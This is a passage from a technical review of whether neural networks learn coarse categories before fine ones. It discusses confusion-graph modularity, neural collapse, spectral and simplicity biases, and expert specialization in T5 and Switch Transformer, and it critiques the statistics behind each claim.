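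The researchers turned each classifier's confusions into a graph with classes as nodes and error rates as edge weights, then searched for the grouping of classes with the highest Q. They describe three stages.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confusions between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | Most run into a few over-predicted classes |
| 26 | 55.0% | Groups such as humans, trees and animals, with many links between them |
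| 71 | 70.3% | More groups, with fewer links between them |

To test particular groupings, Fröhlich and colleagues used a score called assortativity:

r = (share of errors within groups − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The measure r adjusts the shares for group size. If two groups are evenly balanced and 80% of errors stay within a group, r is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means no errors cross between groups, and 0 means errors stay within a group as often as expected by chance.

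For the division into natural and man-made classes, r was already fairly high after one epoch and kept rising. For the 20 official superclasses, r stayed low throughout, although it also rose during training and was higher in deeper layers. The superclasses are poorly suited to this test because they separate similar animals. Mammals, for instance, are split among several superclasses, including small mammals, medium-sized mammals and large carnivores, and the network confuses animals across these groups. When the researchers sorted the classes into six more intuitive groups, such as land animals, humans, and plants and fungi, r came close to its value for the two-way split.

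The network's groups also depend on what else appears in the photographs. In an intermediate layer, flatfish often had a strong link to men and sometimes joined the group of human classes. Many flatfish pictures show an angler holding the fish.

Fröhlich and colleagues warn that part of the high early score comes from the imbalance between the 70 natural classes and the 30 man-made ones. Their control suggests that this part is small, because r stayed slightly below zero throughout training when they assigned classes at random to two groups of the same sizes.

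The over-predicted classes are a bigger problem for the idea of a coarse stage. After one epoch, the classes the network predicted most often were "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". A network that predicted "sea" or "possum" for every natural image and "keyboard" for every man-made one would make all its mistakes on the correct side, so r would be 1. Yet its accuracy could not exceed 3%, which is close to the 3.1% that ResNet-50 had reached. An early split of this kind could come from one crude visual cue and a tendency to predict a few classes, without the network having formed a category of natural things.

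The network favors certain classes partly by chance. When Fröhlich and colleagues kept the same initial weights but changed the order of the training images, "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum" among the favorites, while "keyboard" remained. The favored classes were in different groups by the end of training, so the later groups did not form around them.

Linear classifiers trained on the true labels did not favor the same classes, and early in training they were more accurate than the network. The first epoch's representation therefore contained distinctions that did not yet appear in the outputs. Looking only at the outputs would make these fine distinctions seem to emerge later than they did.

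Boys, girls and babies were still hard to tell apart at the end of training, but 31 people who labeled the same images also confused these classes. Networks learn some fine distinctions late, or never, because the images don't show the differences clearly enough.

A rising Q is weaker evidence than it seems. Fröhlich and colleagues follow the convention that a Q above 0.3 indicates real communities, but no fixed threshold is reliable for a graph that loses edges, as a confusion graph does when the network stops making mistakes. In an extreme case, a vision transformer, which is a transformer that processes patches of an image, made almost no errors on the training images late in training. Q was high, but they note that the groupings no longer meant much.

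The same vision transformer shows that training is not always steady refinement. In its early layers, linear classifiers got better at separating the classes at first and then got worse, and this decline recurred in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers. In ResNet-50, by contrast, linear classifiers improved at every depth until they leveled off.

### Communities of images

In *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021) compute Q on a graph whose nodes are test images, so it doesn't measure modules inside the network, though the title could suggest that. For a given layer, they connect each image to the three images that produce the most similar activity, then use Q to check whether images of the same class are connected. The true labels fix the groups in advance, so the score isn't inflated by a search for the best grouping.

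Q was measured for each of the first 30 epochs in two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. It hardly changed in the shallow layers but rose almost in proportion to accuracy in the deep layers. Most of the separation of classes in the networks' representations therefore occurs in the deep layers. This result doesn't show whether broad groups separate first, because Q was calculated using only single-class labels. Scoring the same graphs again with superclass labels could answer that question.

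### Whether fine learning depends on coarse groups

Even if networks reliably learn groups of classes before single classes, they may not need the groups to learn the single classes. Children usually crawl before they walk, but some learn to walk without crawling. To test whether the second stage depends on the first, researchers have to disturb the groups and check whether the network then learns single classes less well.

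Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*. They tracked features over 55 training runs. The Nature Portfolio *Machine Learning Checklist* they completed for the study lists three kinds of network: the convolutional ResNet-18, a small vision transformer, and a compact transformer with convolutional layers. The datasets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

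The features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. A pattern can involve many neurons, each of which can also take part in many other patterns. The study is therefore about representations, and its features are not modules.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues find three phases of learning. Features useful for the task in general dominate first, then groupings by superclass form, and distinctions between single classes develop last. When the researchers selectively corrupted the boundaries between superclasses, fine distinctions later developed less well. They conclude that learning fine distinctions depends on coherent coarse groups.

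The strength of that conclusion depends on what the corrupted labels are compared with. Labeling some dogs as trucks makes animals and vehicles harder to tell apart, but it also gives the network bad examples of both dogs and trucks. That would hurt fine learning even if it did not depend on the coarse groups. A better control would use the same number of wrong labels within superclasses, such as dogs labeled as wolves. If errors across superclasses hurt fine learning more, dependence becomes more plausible, though those errors may also do more damage simply because they contradict the images more.

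The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, a curriculum that built the coarse groups in advance. It cut what they call differentiation cost 6.7-fold and halved overfitting, the gap between performance on familiar and new images. This suggests that coarse groups can make later learning more efficient. But accuracy was nearly unchanged, so the result is poor evidence that ordinary training needs them. The checklist also mentions a comparison of seven curricula, and a 6.7-fold reduction would mean less if it were the best of seven than if it were typical.

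A curriculum may also build a different representation from the one an ordinary network has early in training. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares a standard AlexNet with a similar network trained from scratch on only four broad labels. The labels came from the standard network's representation, where the four groups overlapped, but in the network trained on those labels the groups occupied separate regions. Coarse training had organized the representation differently, not just produced a blurred version of the standard one. However, the standard network had finished training, so the experiment doesn't rule out a closer match with an early checkpoint.

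Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues describe the early structure as "load-bearing". Ablation would test this directly, but the group acknowledges in a later paper, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), that the vision study did not include a test of load. The later paper tests load in small language models. In a model with 160 million parameters, the researchers identified 51 features that persisted through most of training, and removing all of them raised the loss by 0.90.

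The breakdown of that figure is surprising. Removing the 19 features that were hardest to interpret, many of which responded to stray bytes and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91, with a wide 95% interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which responded to recognizable things such as word endings and connectives, raised it by 0.001. So features can form early, last, and have a broad meaning that people can understand without the model depending on them much. It is still unknown whether the same is true of superclass features in image classifiers.

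### When fine structure comes first

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that every network goes through a coarse stage. It starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the last-layer representations of all images with the same label shrink toward a single point, until the variation within each label is negligible compared with the distances between labels. The centers of these clusters also move to equal distances from one another.

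In a fully collapsed last layer, all classes are equally far apart, so dogs are as far from cats as they are from trucks. Any broad grouping visible there earlier in training has disappeared. A representation can therefore go through a coarse stage and keep no coarse structure afterwards.

Yang and colleagues asked whether the labels alone determine the final arrangement. They took CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and merged its ten classes two at a time into five labels, without regard to meaning. One label, for example, covered both airplanes and dogs. They trained ResNet-18 on the five labels and measured the average squared distance between the last-layer representations of each pair of original classes.

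The network was trained with five labels, each covering two of the ten original classes, such as airplanes and dogs. Images of the same original class drew together first, forming ten clusters, although the labels didn't distinguish between the two classes in a pair. The ten clusters later collapsed into five. If the labels alone had determined the clustering, airplanes would have grouped with dogs as soon as they grouped with other airplanes.

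The collapse was also incomplete, as each of the five final clusters still contained two smaller ones after 1,000 epochs of training. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It identified the original classes in new images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. In a curriculum that begins with coarse labels, a network may therefore learn many fine distinctions before the fine labels arrive. Measuring only from that point would underestimate how much training those distinctions require.

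The reverse experiment produced the opposite order. Yang and colleagues randomly split each of the ten classes in two, giving 20 labels with no visible difference between the halves of a class. The representations again moved toward ten clusters first, and the 20 labels affected them later. The ten original classes remained faintly visible to the end of training.

Both experiments can be explained if similarities among the images shape the representation early and the labels reshape it later. Coarse groups then appear first when the labels are finer than the natural groups in the images, and fine groups appear first when the labels merge things that look different. The experiment with merged labels doesn't contradict the linear theory, since a pair such as airplanes and dogs is not a broad category in that theory's sense. It also doesn't contradict the finding that natural and man-made things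 separate early, because the ten classes may themselves have split off from a few broader clusters, such as animals and vehicles.

How well a network separates classes merged under one label depends partly on how alike they are. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, the network separated only some of the classes within them. It separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but not from each other. It also left crabs mixed with lobsters. The original classes were much easier to separate when the superclasses were put together at random.

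The explanation has limits, because the images alone don't determine whether the fine clusters appear or how strong they are. In the merged CIFAR-10 experiments, the clusters appeared in ResNet and in another convolutional design, DenseNet, but not in VGG, and they were stronger with some training settings than with others.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that comes closer to describing individual neurons than their experiments do. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained on four clusters of data, two for each of two labels. After training, the hidden layer represents two inputs from the same cluster much more similarly than two inputs from different clusters with the same label. In the proof, a neuron's match with a cluster grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that match, as in the quadratic route described earlier. A neuron that starts slightly closer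 to one of two clusters with the same label should therefore come to favor it, and so acquire a fine role without first having a coarse one. However, the theorem assumes that every pair of clusters is equally similar, so the data contain no broad groups for a neuron to learn first.

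## Whether early learning is coarse, or only simple and frequent

Animals and vehicles are easy to tell apart because they differ in color and background, and both are common in image collections. A network that learned simple and frequent patterns first would therefore separate them early, even if the breadth of the categories had no effect. If this explanation is right, a broad category that is hard to detect or rarely needed should be learned late. The CIFAR-10 experiment with merged labels fits this explanation, since the network formed separate clusters for airplanes and dogs before joining them under their shared label.

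### Slow variation before fast

A function has low frequency if its value changes slowly as the input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves with between 5 and 50 cycles. In one version the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so missing it added a hundred times as much squared error. The network still fitted the slow waves first. This preference, called spectral bias, differs from the singular-value account, in which the network learns the strongest pattern first.

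A broad category such as "animal" is a low-frequency function of the pixels only if pictures of animals lie close together. If they are scattered among pictures of vehicles, the function has to switch back and forth. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports spectral bias in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the learned functions had higher frequencies on classes with more varied images. Broad categories are usually more varied than narrow ones, so spectral bias might delay learning them, although this comparison was between single classes.

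A researcher can test whether networks learn some distinctions first because they are coarse or because they are simple by keeping the labels fixed and rearranging the inputs. Rahaman and colleagues did this with their waves by bending the input line into a flower-shaped curve in a plane. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve, so the network could fit the same waves with a simpler function. If a network learned a broad category early with one arrangement of the inputs and late with another, the category's breadth could not explain the order of learning.

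### Simple rules before complex ones

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier working directly on the inputs could account for:

share explained = (I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)) / I(F;Y)

Here Y is the right answer, F is the network's answer and L is the linear classifier's. I(F;Y) is the information F gives about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the information F adds about Y once L is known. The share is 1 if F adds nothing to L.

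The two tasks used images from CIFAR-10. One was to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle. The other was to separate the first five classes on the list from the last five, which separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks. The table gives the shares when the network had caught up with the linear classifier.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Explained by linear classifier | Explained by random classifier of equal accuracy |
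|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The second task contains no broad category, but the network still began with something close to a linear rule. Early learning can therefore be simple without being coarse. The evidence is thinner for this task, because the linear phase ended when the network was only 58% accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues also had to fit the linear classifier to the network's own answers, because many different linear classifiers do equally badly on this task. Fitting it this way makes the classifier more likely to agree with the network.

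The table also shows that a linear rule works much better for the natural division than for the arbitrary one, so simplicity and breadth go together in ordinary data. A decisive test needs a broad category that no linear classifier can detect.

### Averages before higher-order patterns

Simplicity can also be a property of the data a network uses. Low-order statistics of images are the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, while higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made copies of CIFAR-10 that kept only some of these statistics. In the crudest copy, each class consisted of random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real class. For about 50 training steps, a ResNet-18 trained on this noise did as well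 on real photographs as one trained on the photographs. With more realistic copies, made by two kinds of image generator, the match lasted about 1,000 steps for one and 2,000 for the other.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes close to testing whether early learning is coarse or only simple. The researchers sorted the ten classes into two broad groups and trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell the groups apart. One noise copy of the data kept the averages and correlations of each group as a whole, and the other kept those of each of the ten classes. If the network learned broad groups before single classes, training on the ten-class copy should have matched training on the real data for longer. Both copies matched it for the same number of steps, which suggests that the network next learned more complex statistics rather than finer classes. But the labels distinguished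 only the two groups, so the network had less need to learn single classes than an ordinary classifier would.

Images with similar pixel statistics can have very different meanings. Refinetti and colleagues, for example, grouped birds with vehicles because pictures of birds and ships usually have a blue background.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on edited ones. The edits adjusted the pixel values of images from one class to match the statistics of another, but left the pictured object recognizable to a person. Between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, the networks tended to assign an edited image to the class whose statistics it matched, most strongly around step 500. Later they became sensitive to the higher-order structure that the edits had not changed.

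This test helps show what an early category is based on. If a network early in training separates animals from vehicles by shape, it should still classify an airplane with the color statistics of a bird as a vehicle. If it classifies the airplane as a bird, it is using a simple color rule that happens to follow a broad category boundary in ordinary photographs.

### Frequent before rare

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of frequency by training a small network on two independent tasks of equal difficulty. Each task asked whether the number of ones among certain inputs was odd or even, but one task was ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the frequent one. Learning therefore happened in clear stages without any hierarchy, since neither task contained the other.

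The delay depends on the optimizer. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, plain gradient descent takes about ten times as long to learn a skill that is ten times rarer. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient takes at most about twice as long to learn the rare skill as the frequent one, however rare it is. This is because the frequent skill determines nearly all the signs only until the network has almost learned it, after which the rare skill determines them. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the delay is between these two.

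Frequency affects language models in similar ways. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models learn facts only after a long plateau, and that the course of this plateau depends on how often different people, places and other entities occur in the data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that frequency also explains the apparent preference for simplicity. Networks may favor patterns that are disproportionately common, and in natural data these may happen to be the simple ones.

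### Local before global in language

For text, Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of single tokens, token pairs and longer combinations have the same role as averages and correlations in images. They tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text fell early in training, then rose as they learned what real text is like. It fell again late in training because the models had learned to adapt to the artificial text while processing it.

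*Position* cites two further results from 2025. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions follow single-token frequencies very early in training, and Chang and Bergen found that models form a subnetwork for token pairs early. A subnetwork is a division of the weights, but this one has a simple function rather than a broad one.

A model that learns token pairs early can learn fine detail before broad context. If it has learned only pairs, it predicts "Francisco" after "San" whether the document is a recipe or a court ruling. That prediction picks out one word among tens of thousands from a single token of context. The document's subject is much broader information, since it shifts the odds of thousands of words, but recognizing it may take many tokens. Learning pairs first doesn't always conflict with learning coarse distinctions first, because pairs carry some broad information too.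 For instance, the words that follow "the" already help to separate nouns from verbs.

A study of checkpoints from October 2026, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, seems to support the local-first order. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preferred correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". Their tests covered verb tenses, plurals and pronoun agreement, so they mixed word forms with simple grammar. For meaning, they measured how similar a word's embedding (its internal representation) was to its embedding at the end of training.

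| In the Pythia models | Begins | Levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for correct word forms | By about 100 million tokens | 1 to 10 billion tokens |
| Similarity to final embedding | After 1 billion tokens | After 100 billion tokens |

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models become competent in word forms before meaning. The first row is good evidence that word forms come early, but the second measures how similar the embeddings are to the final ones, not what the model knows about meaning. If all the embeddings rotated together late in training, that similarity would change even though the relations between words stayed the same. The measure also depends on how long training lasts. In OLMo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, the similarity leveled off only at about 2 trillion, as one might expect of a measure tied to the last checkpoint. A fairer comparison would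 test both kinds of knowledge by the models' answers.

### Features that take up more room than their use explains

Simplicity, frequency and early learning can also distort the measures researchers use to look for coarse structure. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network eventually learned to output both perfectly, and both mattered equally for its outputs.

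The easy feature still accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share grew while the network was learning the hard feature, long after the network had learned the easy one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

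Suppose the two values of an easy feature lie 4 units apart in the hidden layer, and those of a hard feature lie 1 unit apart in another direction. If the features are balanced and independent, the easy one accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of their combined variance. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would divide the inputs by the easy feature, even though a suitable final layer could read both features without error. In the trained network, the two directions with the most variance also showed only the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues could read the hard one only when they kept at least the top four directions.

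This bias could also make two networks that both compute hard features look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only easy ones. A broad split that is easy and learned early may therefore dominate maps of a representation throughout training, even after finer distinctions have become just as useful. The bias is common but not universal. When ResNets had to report the color, texture and shape of a single object, shape accounted for the most variance, although the networks learned color first.

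In language models, components that account for little of the variance in activity can be enough to preserve most of the accuracy. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (August 2026), Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues broke the activity of seven models into components at several checkpoints. They then looked for small sets of components that would preserve either the activity or the model's predictions. Preserving the activity typically took 73% of the available components, while preserving the predictions took 6.6%. The smaller sets reproduced almost none of the variance but lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Bernas and colleagues did not follow individual concepts from one checkpoint to the next, so their figures don't show when broad or fine concepts appeared.

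### Fitting first, coarse-graining later

*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes that networks first fit their training data quickly and then go through a slow phase of "coarse-graining", a term from physics for replacing many small-scale variables with a few averages. This seems to reverse the order of coarse before fine.

In one study, small transformers were trained on division in modular arithmetic and on combining permutations of five objects. On the division task, the network answered the training examples perfectly after about 5,000 steps but needed about 100,000 to do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Around the time the network finished fitting the training examples, its hidden layers began to lose information about the exact inputs but kept the information needed for the answers.

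This doesn't contradict the coarse-to-fine claim, because "coarse" in the two-phase account means that a representation has discarded details of the input, which could happen with or without a functional partition. The results do count against the looser claim that learning always goes from the general to the particular, since these networks fitted particular examples long before they found the general rule. Language models in pre-training see much of their text only once or a few times, so they may not have a comparable memorizing phase.

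De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that during the slow phase, the boundaries at which different neurons switch on and off may merge, so that several neurons switch together. Groups would then form late, from neurons that had previously behaved differently. That would conflict with the coarse-to-fine claim, but their experiments did not measure this merging.

### Making the broad split hard or rare

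Small artificial datasets could separate these readings. The items could again be canaries, salmon, oaks and roses, each described by a list of zeros and ones. One input would distinguish canaries from salmon and be random for plants, and another would distinguish oaks from roses and be random for animals. The experiment would then vary only what the network needs to tell animals from plants.

| Version | Sign of an animal | Share of plants | First if simplicity or frequency decides | First if breadth decides |
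|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One input | Half | Animal or plant | Animal or plant |
| Complex | Whether the sum of four inputs is odd | Half | Canary or salmon, oak or rose | Animal or plant |
| Rare | One input | One in fifty | Canary or salmon | Animal or plant |

The researcher could tell from the network's mistakes which distinctions it learned first. In the complex version, a network that learned the simple distinctions first would mistake canaries for oaks or roses but not for salmon. In the rare version, the researcher should test the network on equal numbers of animals and plants, because a network that labeled everything an animal would otherwise be right 98% of the time.

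To test the coarse-to-fine claim, the researcher would also have to regroup the neurons at each checkpoint and ablate the groups, because grouping by variance would favor the easy features. If single neurons in the complex version settled into distinguishing canaries from salmon before any animal and plant groups appeared, the usual order would be a product of the data. If their roles kept shifting until those groups had formed, even after the network could tell canaries from salmon, breadth would matter in its own right. Such a test takes little compute with small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data this way at realistic scales because of the cost.

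## Groups of transformer neurons that settle before single neurons

The coarse-to-fine claim comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tracked both groups of neurons and single neurons through pre-training, which none of the work on images did. They showed fairly convincingly that transformers group neurons by function and that some of this grouping exists early. Their evidence that groups form before single neurons take on their roles is much weaker, because an average over many neurons fluctuates less than the individual neurons do, whichever is learned first.

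### Scoring neurons on 576 small jobs

The researchers broke "function" down into 576 yes-or-no questions, which they call sub-functions. Of these, 529 are about which of two senses a word has in a sentence, such as "bank" meaning a riverbank or a lender. Another 39 are about whether a factual statement is true or contains a randomly swapped name, and each covers one relation, such as a person's place of birth. The remaining eight come from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

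To score a neuron on a sub-function, the researchers recorded its highest activity on any token of each test sentence and sorted the sentences by that activity. They then computed the average precision, which is high if the "yes" sentences come first. At each "yes" in the sorted list, they calculated the share of sentences so far that were "yes", then averaged these shares. For the order yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score is 0.83. A neuron can also be informative by having low activity, so they scored the reversed activities too and kept the higher result. A useless neuron scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. An expert's score is the mean of its neurons' scores.

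Experts and neurons were compared on the same 576 questions, so "coarse" here describes the size of the unit, not the breadth of its function. For example, a group of neurons could settle early as the best at telling river banks from lending banks, which is a very narrow function. The linear theory and the image studies are about broad distinctions, so they support this result less than the shared word "coarse" suggests.

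### Dividing a layer that has no experts

One of the two models, Switch Transformer, is a mixture-of-experts model. Every second layer has 16 experts, and a router sends each token to one of them. The other model, T5, has ordinary feed-forward layers, so the researchers had to find groups of neurons in it.

The researchers grouped neurons using a method from *MoEfication* (2021), which clusters them by their incoming weights. The algorithm places 16 centers among the neurons' weight vectors and assigns an equal number of neurons to each, keeping the distances between neurons and their centers small. It then moves each center to the mean of its neurons and repeats. A feed-forward layer in the base version of T5 has 3,072 neurons, so each group, called an expert, has 192. *MoEfication* also describes an alternative method, which groups neurons that are often active together. In this study,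 the grouping only labeled the neurons and did not change what T5 computed.

Neurons with similar incoming weights respond to similar inputs, so they tend to get similar scores. Some concentration of function in T5's experts therefore follows from how the algorithm built them. Switch Transformer is a cleaner case because its groups existed before training. Even there, an expert's neurons all learn from the same tokens, because the router sends tokens to whole experts.

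### Experts with more than their share of specialists

For each sub-function, Zhang and colleagues picked out the top-scoring 1% of neurons in a layer, which is about 31 in T5. If these were spread at random over 16 experts, each expert would get about two. They added up each expert's count of these neurons over all sub-functions of one kind, and called the expert functional if a total that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The table gives the percentage of experts that were functional.

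| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained, random groups | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T5, trained, random groups | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, trained, clustered experts | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Switch, untrained, random groups | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch, trained, random groups | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Switch, trained, built-in experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |

Surprisingly, about a quarter of the random groups in trained models count as functional for word senses, when one in a thousand should. The test treats the sub-functions as independent, but the same neurons often do well on many of them. In the extreme case, the same 31 neurons would rank highest on all 529 word-sense questions. A random group containing four of them would then have a total of 2,116, compared with an expected 1,025 or so, and would easily count as functional.

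The real experts should therefore be compared with random groups in the same trained model. Their lead over these groups is modest for word senses and large for tasks. Testing one sub-function at a time, as in an appendix to the study, avoids the problem. Under this test, random groups pass 0.1% of the time, as they should, while 3% to 4% of T5's experts and 10% to 14% of Switch's experts pass. This is the study's best evidence that neurons with the same function are concentrated in the same experts.

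Neurons that were good at factual questions were also good at tasks more often than in an untrained model. The functions therefore share some of their neurons, and the grouping is not evidence that each expert does one job.

### Damaging the experts

To test whether the model depends on its functional experts, the researchers divided each T5 layer more finely, into 96 experts. They ranked the experts by their scores on four language tasks and added random noise to the activity of the top-ranked ones in the last four layers. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, or about 3% of all the experts, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. Above 6%, disturbing experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of high-scoring single neurons.

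Zhang and colleagues conclude that neurons in an expert cooperate. A simpler explanation is possible. If the noise is independent for each neuron, the expected squared size of the disturbance is

noise variance × (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + …)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the outgoing weights of the disturbed neurons. This sum depends on how large the weights are and not on whether the neurons belong together. High-scoring experts may simply have larger outgoing weights. The researchers compared them with randomly chosen neurons, but a comparison with randomly chosen experts, matched for the size of their weights, would have been more informative.

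The damage also extended to five tasks that were not used to choose the experts. This suggests that the experts matter for language tasks in general, but they would count as modules only if the model could still distinguish word senses and recall facts without them.

The effect in Switch Transformer was much smaller. The researchers restricted the router in the last four layers to certain experts, then trained the outgoing weights and routers on 128 examples of each task. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 73.2% with all experts available, 74.5% with only functional experts and 72.8% with only non-functional ones. Removing the functional experts therefore lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, and accuracy rose on two of the tasks. The extra training may have let the remaining experts compensate.

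### What settled when

To test whether experts settle before single neurons, Zhang and colleagues trained a T5 and a Switch Transformer from scratch on 40 gigabytes of web text for 200,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 5,000. At each checkpoint they ranked the experts in a layer by their scores on one sub-function. They compared each ranking with the one at the next checkpoint using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged the correlations over sub-functions and layers, then repeated the procedure for single neurons.

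The correlation reached 0.9 after about 30,000 steps (15% of training) for experts and about 150,000 steps (75%) for neurons. Random groups of neurons also settled later than the experts. In a separate measurement, the share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed fairly level, though in Switch Transformer it fluctuated strongly around step 20,000. The researchers concluded that "coarse-to-fine is the inner mechanism of pre-training".

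### Why an average looks settled first

A group's average can pass a correlation of 0.9 long before its members do, as the earlier example of jittery neuron scores showed. With T5's groups of 192 neurons, this can happen with even less shared variation. Suppose that 5% of the variance in neuron scores is lasting and shared by the whole group, 45% is lasting but specific to each neuron, and 50% fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. Single neurons then correlate at 0.50 between checkpoints, and experts at about 0.95. The averages of random groups also correlate at only 0.50, so comparing experts with the study's random groups doesn't remove the effect of averaging.

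The same model can produce both dates in the study. In the next table, every lasting part is fixed from the start and only the fluctuation changes. The fluctuation's variance is a little over twice that of the lasting parts at 15% of training, and it halves with every further 14% of training.

| Share of training completed | Single neurons | Random groups | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
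| 15% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Experts reach 0.9 at 15% and neurons at 75%, even though no neuron or group has changed its role. The starting size and halving time are arbitrary, and other values would give different dates. The table shows only that we can't tell from the dates alone which roles came first.

Zhang and colleagues note that correlations are comparable even though a layer has far more neurons than experts. They are right about the number of items in a ranking, but the difficulty here is how many neurons each item represents.

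The fluctuation need not be measurement error. The test sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so a changed score reflects changed weights. Single neurons were less steady than experts, but a neuron can keep fluctuating after it has learned its role. The coarse-to-fine claim requires that single neurons were still learning their roles after the experts had settled.

### What the gap does establish

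If T5's experts were arbitrary sets of neurons, they would settle no faster than random sets. They did settle faster, so the neurons in each expert must have had something lasting in common early on. Together with the early rise in functional experts, this makes a good case for an important part of the finding, that some grouping exists within the first 15% of training.

The grouping could be very weak, though. If single neurons correlate at 0.50, neurons in a group of 192 need to share only 2% of their variance for the group means to correlate at 0.9. Each built-in expert in Switch Transformer is a full feed-forward block, so its mean covers more neurons than the mean of a T5 group, and an even smaller shared fraction would be enough.

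The neurons in a group might also share something that has little to do with specialization. Suppose one expert in Switch Transformer receives more training tokens than the others and ends up slightly better at everything. It would rank first on all 576 sub-functions at every checkpoint, and the rankings would look settled even though no expert had specialized. Subtracting each expert's average over all sub-functions before ranking would remove this advantage.

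For T5, whose groups came from the last checkpoint, the gap also can't reveal an earlier division that later dissolved.

### Settled between neighbors, changed by the end

Small changes between neighboring checkpoints, which keep their correlation high, can also still add up to large changes over a whole run. In an appendix to the 2023 study, the researchers checked whether Switch Transformer used the same experts to distinguish the senses of similar words. In the lowest layer with experts, this tendency appeared quickly and lasted. In three higher layers, it rose at the same time but then declined steadily to zero, which shows that experts can change substantially after the first stage of training.

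Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared the first available checkpoint with the last in two open mixture-of-experts models. They measured how much each neuron contributes to a layer's output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and summed these scores for each expert. The table shows average rank correlations. Its middle column roughly estimates the correlation expected if each change were lasting and unrelated to the previous ones, calculated by multiplying the neighboring correlations together.

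| | Neighboring checkpoints | First and last, if changes were lasting and unrelated | First and last, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neurons | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| OLMoE, experts | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| OpenMoE, neurons | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| OpenMoE, experts | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

In both models, experts look steadier than neurons from one checkpoint to the next, as in the 2023 study, but over the whole run the rankings of experts changed almost as much as those of neurons. OpenMoE is especially relevant because its first checkpoint comes 18% of the way to its last, at 200 billion of 1.1 trillion tokens. Experts should have largely settled by then, but their ranking correlated at only 0.53 with their final ranking.

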